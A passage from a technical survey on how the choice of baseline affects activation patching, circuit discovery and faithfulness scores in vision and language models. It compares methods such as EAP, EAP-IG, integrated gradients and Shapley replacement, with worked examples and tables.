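|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 45 |
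| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

(Layers are numbered from zero.) The critical word had little effect in the image pairs. So an experimenter who replaced only the edited image tokens in a late layer would conclude that they don't matter, even though the verdict depended on them in earlier layers.

Results from the early layers also show roughly how well the images in a pair match. In the text pairs, which differ at exactly one token, copying that token in an early layer recovers nearly the whole difference. Copying the edited region of an image generally recovers less, which is consistent with the images also differing outside that region. The comparison is imperfect because the text and image pairs also used different instructions and pictures.

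At the last token, the exact counterfactual seems to matter less. The researchers averaged the difference between safe and unsafe activations over all the other pairs and added this average to the unsafe run. In late layers, this changed the verdict about as well as copying the activation from the matching image, and sometimes pushed it further. They tried this only at the last token, where information from the whole input has come together. It might not work at the edited region, where the edit varies from pair to pair.

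### Adding a word to the picture

Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuit that lets written text mislead OpenCLIP. Writing "zebra" in large letters on photographs made the model predict "zebra" about 23% of the time. Since the mistake is the behaviour to explain, the photograph with the text is the clean image, and the same photograph without the text is the corrupted one.

This pair holds more fixed than any of the others, since the object and background are the same and every token position corresponds. The main exception is the area under the letters, which is visible in only one version. The letters were large in one set of images, small and scattered in a second, and along the border in a third.

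To test these circuits, the researchers steered the model instead of replacing activations. They averaged the difference between activations with and without text over 160 pairs, then subtracted that direction along the circuit's edges wherever it was present. The results average over 13 words that misled the model effectively:

| Text | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
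|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report results at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of that drop is limited evidence. The change in accuracy on ordinary images is more useful. Accuracy falls only slightly in the large-text and small-text cases, but by about seven points for text along the border. Steering along edges outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the model's accuracy had started to collapse, so the choice of edges matters.

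Removing the text also affects edges that respond to any writing, or just to the sharp outlines of letters, so it doesn't isolate the meaning of the word. An experimenter who wanted the pathway for the word itself could replace "zebra" with another word of similar length, so that both images contain writing.

### Tokens that the edit didn't touch

Even a perfect edit to an image affects more than one place inside the model. To test this, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. Each shape exactly filled one or more image patches, so they could delete a shape without leaving a trace or changing any other patch. The model counted from 1 to 10 with 100% accuracy.

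In the basic experiment, the clean image contains two shapes, A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A. The researchers copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time and in both directions:

| Activations copied | Layers where this changed the count |
|---|---|
| The patches where B is present or missing | Early |
| The patches of A, which look the same in both images | Middle |
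| The class token | Final |

The second row is surprising because A is in both images, yet copying its activation from one run to the other changed the model's count. When Huang and Chang copied A's middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the model answered 2. Copying it the other way made the model answer 1 for an image with two shapes. By the middle layers, the token for A had picked up information about the rest of the image, so copying the token moved that information too.

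The copied information wasn't an exact count. In one test, copying the rectangle's activation from a three-shape image into a run where the rectangle was the only shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The pattern was the same across 20 pairs of images.

Huang and Chang also trained simple classifiers to read the count from individual tokens. These did poorly on shape tokens in the middle layers, where copying changed the answer, and scored above 90% in the final layers, where copying had no effect. Classifiers could read the count from the class token by the middle layers, but copying that token affected the answer only at the end of the network. So even if a classifier can't detect the zebra from a token, the token may still be unsafe to use as a baseline.

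This affects both edited and unrelated images. If an experimenter replaces only the patches that showed a zebra, the surrounding grass tokens may still carry information about the zebra from the middle layers onward. If the baseline comes from a photograph of a goldfinch, even a token that shows plain sky may carry information about the goldfinch. The model was small and had a single task, so how strongly this happens with photographs remains to be measured.

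### Moving real activations into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, make attribution maps using the tendency of tokens to gather context. Their method, CAAP, reverses the direction of a standard faithfulness test. It inserts activations from the real photograph into a run on a blank image, which supplies the baseline for everything else.

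To score a patch, the method takes the activations for the three-by-three block of patches centred on it from the real run and inserts them into the blank run, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the model. The other patches keep their stored blank activations. The class token attends to this mixture, and the resulting class score is the patch's attribution. Repeating this for every patch gives the map.

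Izadi and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that change only pixels. One pastes the same block into a blank image, and the other removes it from the real image. These are the insertion minus deletion scores on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Model | Pasting pixels | Removing pixels | Inserting activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 13.88 | 10.86 | 30.75 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 31.47 | 11.98 | 41.52 |
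| DINOv2-L/14 | 29.62 | 20.36 | 36.98 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.17 | 18.79 | 33.28 |

The figures for pasting pixels are the published insertion scores minus the published deletion scores. The paper prints lower differences (10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16), which don't match those scores. Inserting activations scores higher either way, but if the separate scores are right, its lead on DeiT3 is only about two points. In the main comparison, CAAP also beat nine other attribution methods on three of the four models.

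Izadi and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that a patch pasted into a blank image loses the context the model normally uses to interpret it. A piece of zebra leg on its own may look like striped cloth, whereas its activation from the real run already includes information from the rest of the animal. This also makes the map harder to interpret because, as in the counting experiment, a token can carry evidence from elsewhere, so a high score doesn't prove that the evidence was in that patch. The researchers limit the problem by stopping two thirds of the way through the layers. Going further made the maps score worse, which the researchers attribute to tokens in later layers mixing in more of the background.

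They also tried five blank images: black, white, the dataset's mean colour, noise and blurred noise. The faithfulness scores barely changed on any of the four models, which seems to contradict the many results where the choice of baseline mattered. One likely reason is that the insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the patches. If a white blank raises the "zebra" score by the same amount for every inserted patch, the order and the result stay the same. But a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the size of the model's output, so a shift like that can change it.

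## How the baseline changes the faithfulness score and the circuit found

A hypothetical model with two heads shows how the baseline affects a circuit's faithfulness score. The object head responds to the animal, the background head responds to the animal's surroundings, and the model's score for "zebra" is the sum of their outputs. On a photograph of a zebra in grassland, the object head outputs 4 and the background head outputs 2, so the model's score is 6.

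Suppose an experimenter proposes a circuit that contains only the object head. To test it, they leave the object head alone and set the background head to its baseline value. They also need m(all ablated), the output with both heads at their baseline values. The normalised score F is the circuit's output minus m(all ablated), divided by the full model's output minus m(all ablated).

| Baseline | Object head | Background head | m(circuit) | m(all ablated) | F |
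|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Dataset mean | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5/4.5 = 0.78 |
| Zebra painted out | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Random other image | −1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

The circuit gets a perfect score with the painted-out photograph, even though it omits a head that supplies a third of the model's output. The grassland remains when the zebra is removed, so the background head outputs 2 for both pictures, and ablating it replaces 2 with 2. The denominator also shrinks to 4, the amount the zebra adds to a picture of grassland. The object head supplies all 4, so the score is correct, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the background. Żukowska and colleagues chose inpainting to leave such background pathways out.

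The result reverses if the baseline photograph keeps the zebra and replaces the grassland with a plain studio wall. The baseline values might then be 4 for the object head and 0 for the background head. The object-head circuit would score (4 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 0, and a circuit containing only the background head would score 1.

Because this model only adds its heads' outputs, F is the circuit's share of the difference between the model's output on the photograph and its output on the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the same difference among pixels. In a real network the heads interact, so if two circuits split the model between them, their scores may not add up to 1.

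The older percentage, which subtracts nothing, gives 67%, 83%, 100% and 50% for the four baselines in the table. Normalising narrows the range here, but the score still depends on the baseline.

### Published circuits under different tests

Real circuits in language models show similar shifts. Miller and colleagues took circuits that other researchers had published and varied the way they tested them. They describe a test by six choices:

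| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | Components, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Baseline value | Zero, mean, noise, or activations from another input |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Destroy the behaviour, or restore it |
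| Where | The circuit, or its complement |

They compared the tests used in seven earlier studies, and no two studies had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient of a gift. The researchers who discovered the circuit replaced the outputs of attention heads outside it with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues reran the test with activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, and the percentage was systematically lower. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

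Ablating edges instead of components also raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged, but in Parodi and colleagues' experiments on register tokens, the number of images in the average had little effect.

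The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before computing the percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 8 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Averaging first gives 3/4.5, or 67%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score the second way on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

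The most extreme result comes from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a language model, for recalling which sport a famous player plays. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the model ranks the right sport above two others, so guessing gives 33%. With every component set to its mean activation, the model got roughly a third right. When activations from a prompt about another player were used instead of the means, it got 0%, and so did the circuit. The other player always has a different sport, so the inserted activations favour a wrong answer. Normalising the score wouldn't help, because the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model. The circuit was proposed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so the 0% doesn't refute the original work.

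Nobody knows the true circuit in these trained models, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every string. The circuit therefore doesn't need the edge when its activations are replaced with those from another string, which carry the same positions, but does need it when they are replaced with zeros, which erase that information.

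This explained why three search methods had failed to fully recover the correct circuits for two such programs in earlier work. Other researchers had defined those circuits by zero ablation, but the search methods use or approximate resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resample ablation instead, and made all three methods work on edges, all three recovered them perfectly.

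### What carries over to images

The score is calculated the same way for any model, and a competing answer has the same effect on it. If an experimenter tests a zebra circuit with activations from a horse photograph and scores it by whether "zebra" ranks above "horse", the ablated components all favour "horse", as in the sports example. The position example also has a close counterpart in images. Position vectors are the same for every image, so activations from another image preserve them, while zeros don't. An edge that carries only position can therefore appear in a circuit found with zeros but not in one found with another photograph.

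The sizes of the gaps don't carry over to images. The prompts in these studies follow templates, so averaging over the third word of every prompt preserves that word's grammatical role. Photographs have no template, so averaging over the 57th patch preserves much less. Ablating only certain token positions also makes less sense when the zebra can be anywhere in the frame.

Some evidence suggests that resampling is also the harsher choice in vision models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced neuron activations in language models and vision transformers with zeros, means, activations from other inputs (resampling), or the value at the peak of each neuron's distribution. The least damaging method varied with the model and the conditions, but resampling usually hurt performance most. This fits the lower scores that Miller and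 colleagues found with resampling, and Li and Janson's argument that activations from random inputs hurt performance at least as much, on average, as the best constant. None of this applies to a painted-out copy of the same photograph, which can be much gentler than a mean, as in the two-head model.

Pochinkov and colleagues measured the damage from removing neurons, not how well a circuit works on its own. No study seems to have scored the same vision circuit under several baselines. For now, the size of the baseline's effect on a vision circuit has to be inferred from language models, tests of single components and pixel experiments.

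### Estimating every edge from gradients

The baseline also affects the search for a circuit. Switching every edge in turn and measuring the change is slow, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

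EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean input, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted input, and L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference. The gradient comes from the clean run. The experimenter keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations, which is often wrong. On one task, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effects of switching the edges, and the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects. If the gradient is zero at the clean input, the score is zero even if switching the edge would change the loss.

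This is the problem that integrated gradients solves for pixels. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the solution for edges and called the result EAP-IG. They replace the single gradient with an average over m inputs on the way from the corrupted input x′ to the clean input x:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

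The corrupted input serves as the baseline, as the black or blurred image does in integrated gradients. It sets the difference in the first bracket and the starting point of the path.

Suppose an edge carries 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − value), which rises until the value reaches 1 and then stays flat. Switching the edge to its corrupted value lowers the output from 1 to 0. EAP gives the edge a score of 0, because the output is flat where the edge's value is 2. If the edge's value changes linearly with the input, EAP-IG with five steps measures the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated fall is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true 1. If a different corrupted input gave the edge a value of 1, the output would be 1 in both runs. The edge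 would then have no effect and EAP-IG would correctly score it 0, so whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the corrupted input.

Completeness doesn't carry over from pixels to edges in EAP-IG, because the method interpolates between inputs and a hidden activation needn't change linearly when the input does. Hanna and colleagues mention a similar method that interpolates between the components' outputs instead, but it is slower and performs about as well.

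On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG with five steps found circuits that were at least as faithful as EAP's, and far more faithful on some tasks. For matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. For naming the recipient of a gift, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with logit difference as the measure, while circuits chosen by actually patching each edge exceeded 0.8.

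In text, the path exists only among the vectors that represent words, because there is no word halfway between "John" and "Sally". With images, every point on the path is a picture. If W is the linear map that turns a patch's pixels into a token and p is the patch's position vector, then

α(Wx + p) + (1 − α)(Wx′ + p) = W(αx + (1 − α)x′) + p

Blending the tokens of two images therefore gives the same result as blending the images and then converting them to tokens. If the corrupted image is a horse, the images along the path are double exposures of a horse and a zebra. If it is the original photograph with the zebra painted out, a translucent zebra gradually appears on unchanged grassland. The training data probably contained few such images, so the concern about unnatural blends in integrated gradients also applies to circuit searches.

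Żukowska and colleagues adapted EAP and EAP-IG to vision transformers. On a ViT-Base classifier, EAP's circuits were hardly better than random ones of the same size. EAP-IG did better, but it needed many more edges than their own search. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference, so a coarse path probably doesn't explain the extra edges. EAP would be expected to do poorly if the class score is nearly flat around an intact photograph, as Sturmfels and colleagues found in an older network.

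### Finding a circuit and testing it

An experimenter uses a baseline twice, once to decide which edges matter and again to test the resulting circuit. Suppose a search on the two-head model removes a head whenever setting it to its baseline value lowers the score by less than 1.5:

| Baseline used in the search | Fall from ablating object head | Fall from ablating background head | Circuit found |
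|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 2 | Both heads |
| Dataset mean | 3.5 | 1 | Object head |
| Zebra painted out | 4 | 0 | Object head |
| Random other image | 5 | 3 | Both heads |
| Zebra kept, grassland replaced | 0 | 2 | Background head |

The search rule and the model never change, yet the search finds three different circuits.

Testing the circuit with the same baseline used in the search makes the argument circular. With the painted-out photograph, the search drops the background head because its output is the same in both pictures, which is also why the circuit scores 1.00 in the test. That score shows only that the search removed nothing that makes a difference under this baseline. It can't show that the baseline left some of the evidence for "zebra" in place. Testing the same circuit with zeros gives 0.67, which reveals the omission.

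Żukowska and colleagues use painted-out photographs for both steps, although the measure changes from the class's logit to accuracy.

Using the same baseline for the search and the test doesn't guarantee a high faithfulness score. EAP's estimates can be wrong, and edges that seem unimportant one at a time can matter together. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, the circuits whose scores stalled at 0.6 were found and tested with the same kind of corrupted prompt. A matched test is therefore a fair check on the search method, though a high score is poor evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

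Hanna and colleagues expected that mean ablation would have given them similar results, but they didn't test this. Miller and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the expectation isn't safe. A larger set of scores comes from Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used six search methods to find circuits for the gift-recipient task in GPT-2 small, then scored each circuit in two ways:

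| Search method | Needs corrupted prompts | Score with corrupted activations | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Yes | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP (EAP-IG with a curved path) | Yes | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| ACDC (removes edges one at a time) | Yes | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| IBCircuit (learns which parts to keep) | No | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| CD-T (tracks each part's contribution) | No | 0.894 | 1.000 |

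The ranking of the methods depends on the baseline used in the test. Three methods tie for first when the test uses corrupted activations, but one of them falls to fifth when it uses zeros. All four methods that search with corrupted prompts do worse when the test uses zeros, while the two that need only clean prompts do better. We would expect this pattern if circuits score better when the search and the test use the same baseline.

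The two tests in this comparison differ in more than their baseline, because the one with corrupted activations switches edges and the one with zeros removes whole components. The results also cover only six circuits on one task. In larger models with the same setting, circuits kept about 70% of the components, so a perfect score may not be hard to reach.

The gap can be much larger. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned language model. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.85 with corrupted activations and −2.61 with zeros. With zero ablation, the model's refusal measure on harmful requests was lower than the full model's on harmless requests. Zeros may have broken something the circuit depends on, or the circuit may have left out components whose output hardly differs between harmful and harmless requests.

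A drop in the faithfulness score under a new baseline can have different causes. The object-head circuit scores lower with zeros, at 0.67, because it leaves out something the model uses. In another model, the score might fall because zeros push later layers outside their usual range. An experimenter has to find out which has happened before concluding that the circuit is incomplete.

### Repeated searches and stable circuits

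Two searches can also find different circuits when they use the same kind of baseline. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class, the circuits had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of 150 edges each, an overlap of 0.7 means that they share about 124 edges and each has about 26 of its own. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that an early choice between edges with similar functions affects later choices, so small differences grow during the search.

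Given these figures, if circuits found with inpainting and with averages overlapped by 0.7, the difference could come entirely from the choice of photographs. To show that the baseline matters, an experimenter would need to repeat the search several times with each baseline, using different photographs, and check whether circuits found with different baselines overlap less than circuits found with the same baseline.

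Different edges don't necessarily mean a different mechanism either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a language model sees a sequence of tokens, then its beginning again, and has to continue it. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But each circuit also worked on tokens from the other frequency groups. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

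Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the type of ablation can change the circuit a search recovers, but they varied the inputs rather than the baseline. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate ablations had shown that the rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed in both edges and behaviour.

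Component overlap alone can't show whether two circuits really differ. Hanna and colleagues compared two language circuits whose components overlapped by 0.58, one for naming the country a capital belongs to and one for naming the category a word belongs to. They tested each circuit on the other's task. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. The same approach would also work for baselines, by testing each circuit under the baseline used to find the other. In the two-head model, this test shows a real difference, because the circuit with both heads scores 1 under every baseline but the object-head circuit scores only 0.67 with zeros.

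Such tests must keep only the edges that the search selected. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected any of them, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. In the simplified graph that Żukowska and colleagues use for ViT-Base, a first-layer attention head has 24 outgoing edges. If the circuit contained only one of them, this looser test would keep all 24, so fewer edges would carry baseline values.

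Another approach is to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take any search method and run it many times, randomly deleting most of the images each time. They include a component if nearly all the runs select it, exclude it if nearly all the runs reject it, and otherwise make no decision, which leaves it out of the circuit. If p is the probability of deleting each image and τ is the required level of agreement, the decisions stay the same for any

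r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee is statistical, because it relies on a finite number of runs, but the experimenter can set the confidence level.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on two ResNets, a vision transformer and GPT-2. On unusual images, such as those from shifted versions of ImageNet, the certified vision circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. Some of the unstable components that the method leaves out therefore seem to reflect quirks of the sample. For example, an ordinary circuit for "African crocodile" included a neuron that responded to birds, but the certified circuit did not.

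The guarantee covers changes to the images but not changes to the baseline. If the two heads gave the outputs in the first table for every zebra photograph, a search with painted-out photographs would reject the background head in every run, and a search with zeros would select it in every run. Both circuits would be certified as stable even though they differ.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses methods for proving properties of neural networks to find circuits in vision models. These circuits are guaranteed to match the full model for every baseline within a continuous range of patched values, instead of for a single baseline. But the experimenter still has to choose the range, and one centred on activations from a painted-out photograph might not include zeros or activations from a photograph of a horse.

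## Whether any baseline can be justified on principle

If the baseline changes both the score and the circuit, experimenters need to justify their choice of baseline independently of the results. Researchers have proposed five criteria: the baseline should produce a neutral output, follow from axioms, keep the input natural, do as little damage as possible, or match the question. Much of the theory concerns input features, such as pixels or table columns, and applying it to activations takes an extra step.

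### A neutral output

If the model's output on the baseline is zero, completeness means the attributions add up to its whole output on the image. In a circuit test, if the fully ablated model's output is zero, F is the circuit's share of the full model's output.

Many images meet this criterion, as with Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, so it doesn't determine which one to use. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and requiring a score of zero imposes only one equation on them. Requiring equal scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes imposes 999 equations, which would typically still leave a set of solutions with about 149,500 dimensions.

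A raw score of zero also means little by itself. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes which images score zero. A logit difference avoids this problem, but a difference of zero means only that the two chosen classes score equally. An image with equal scores for "zebra" and "horse" may have a much higher score for "goldfinch".

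Even a neutral output leaves the activations open. In the two-head model, the object head outputs 4 and the background head outputs 2 on the zebra photograph. Three baselines with an output of zero give the object-head circuit very different scores:

| Object head's baseline | Background head's baseline | m(all ablated) | m(circuit) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
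| −2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |

The zero-feature image has the same weakness, since it controls only the last set of features. Neutrality is more useful for checking a baseline than for choosing one. If the all-ablated model confidently predicts "goldfinch", the baseline contains something the model uses to identify goldfinches.

### The axioms of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has unusually strong mathematical support. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, list five properties that it satisfies:

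- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').
- **Sensitivity:** an input that the function ignores gets no attribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry:** two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baseline values get equal attributions.

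Any method with the first four properties is a weighted average of methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also has the fifth.

But the theorem takes the baseline as given. Like completeness, the other properties hold for every baseline, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes, so they can't be used to choose one. The conflicting attributions in the earlier two-pixel model satisfy all five. Averaging over many baselines doesn't help, because somebody then has to choose the distribution of baselines.

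*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a further limit on what an attribution can reveal about how the model behaves near the image, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The limit applies to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

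One pixel is enough to show the idea. Suppose its value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to be f(0.8) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Effect of brightening slightly from 0.8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Raises the score | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Lowers the score | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | Raises the score | −2 |

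Models A and B have the same attribution but respond to brightening in opposite ways. A and C can be identical around 0.8 and still have attributions with opposite signs. The theorem generalises this to any rule that tries to detect a local behaviour from the attribution alone:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour across the models that have it, and specificity is its lowest chance of reporting that it is absent across the models that don't. Random guessing already achieves equality.

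The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight on pixel values outside the neighbourhood, which a black baseline does unless the pixel is itself nearly black. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

The theorem describes the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on three datasets of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, which use no baseline, also did little better, so the baseline can't be the only problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a separate limit that arises even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features.

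*Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem in summarising it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, since integrated gradients is both complete and linear. Model A's attribution of 1 also correctly explains why its score differs from the baseline's. The theorem rules out using that number to infer local behaviour, and changing the baseline doesn't help as long as the assumptions hold. The theorem doesn't cover circuit tests, which measure the effect of an intervention directly.

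### Staying close to natural images

A classifier can respond to whatever is used to cover part of an image, a problem called missingness bias. Using a natural baseline instead therefore seems reasonable, but researchers disagree about what counts as natural.

Marginal replacement draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the features that remain. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the remaining features. If S is the set of features kept, the model's average output is

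marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where x_S holds the kept values and X is a random case from the data. Shapley values turn these averages into attributions. With two features, the value for feature 1 is its average effect when added first and when added second:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how the two kinds of replacement differ. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the input being explained, both are 1.

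| Features kept | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ in the third row. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional average is 1. Under marginal replacement, x₁ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature, while the marginal ones are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and its average.

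Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement because the model never uses x₂. They draw on the theory of causation. Somebody can set each of a model's inputs independently, even if the corresponding features always occur together in the world. Removing a feature is an intervention on those inputs, so it should break the feature's link to the others.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional replacement. Marginal replacement combines features from unrelated cases, so with handwritten digits it produces scattered pixels from different digits. They also built an artificial test with 20 features, in which outliers break the usual pattern in the first five. Marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with more noise. Conditional values failed far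 less often.

Frye and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can keep marginal values from revealing a model's use of a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to stop depending directly on a person's sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases, so any bias largely remained. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

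This example also shows why conditional replacement is poorly suited to circuit work. The model f = x₁ and a second model, g = x₂, give the same output on every case in the data, and both have conditional Shapley values of (0.25, 0.25). Their marginal values are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g. Someone checking for bias may want the same explanation for two models whose outputs match. A circuit researcher wants to know which route the model uses, and conditional values don't show that.

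Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional feature rankings depends on the application. When they changed each loan applicant's top-ranked features to the average, the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. But when 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, conditional rankings recovered more of those genes.

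The design of the loan test favours marginal values. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average, which is also the effect of setting the feature to that average. Janzing and colleagues use the same quantity as the correct answer in their experiments. Their causal argument supports marginal replacement better than either test does.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal replacement. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective, but *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses it. Recent releases of widely used Shapley software default to marginal replacement, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).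 Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, show that changing a model's behaviour on unlikely inputs can manipulate both kinds of explanation. They propose new axioms that only one alternative satisfies. That alternative breaks some of the older axioms, so a user still has to decide which axioms matter.

Conditional replacement may also fail to remove the object from an image. If a zebra is cut out of the middle of a herd, the most natural filling is another zebra. In the f = x₁ example, x₁ can always be inferred from x₂, so removing x₁ alone changes nothing. Żukowska and colleagues avoid this by filling the hole with background. Their pictures may look natural, but a faithful model of photographs would usually fill the hole with something else.

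### Doing the least damage

Li and Janson justify their fitted constant by asking how well the model could perform, at best, without the component. Every constant removes the same information, so the least damaging one should give the cleanest measure of what the component contributed.

Li and Janson's method also doesn't require a counterfactual image. They consider constructing such inputs subjective, since each task needs its own, and point out that some behaviours may have no suitable pairs. Their method still needs a loss and a dataset, though, and both affect the result.

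Suppose a head outputs 10 for zebras and 0 for horses, and the model's output is simply the head's output. Squared error makes the mean the best constant, while absolute error makes it the median:

| Share of zebras in the dataset | Best constant, squared error | Best constant, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
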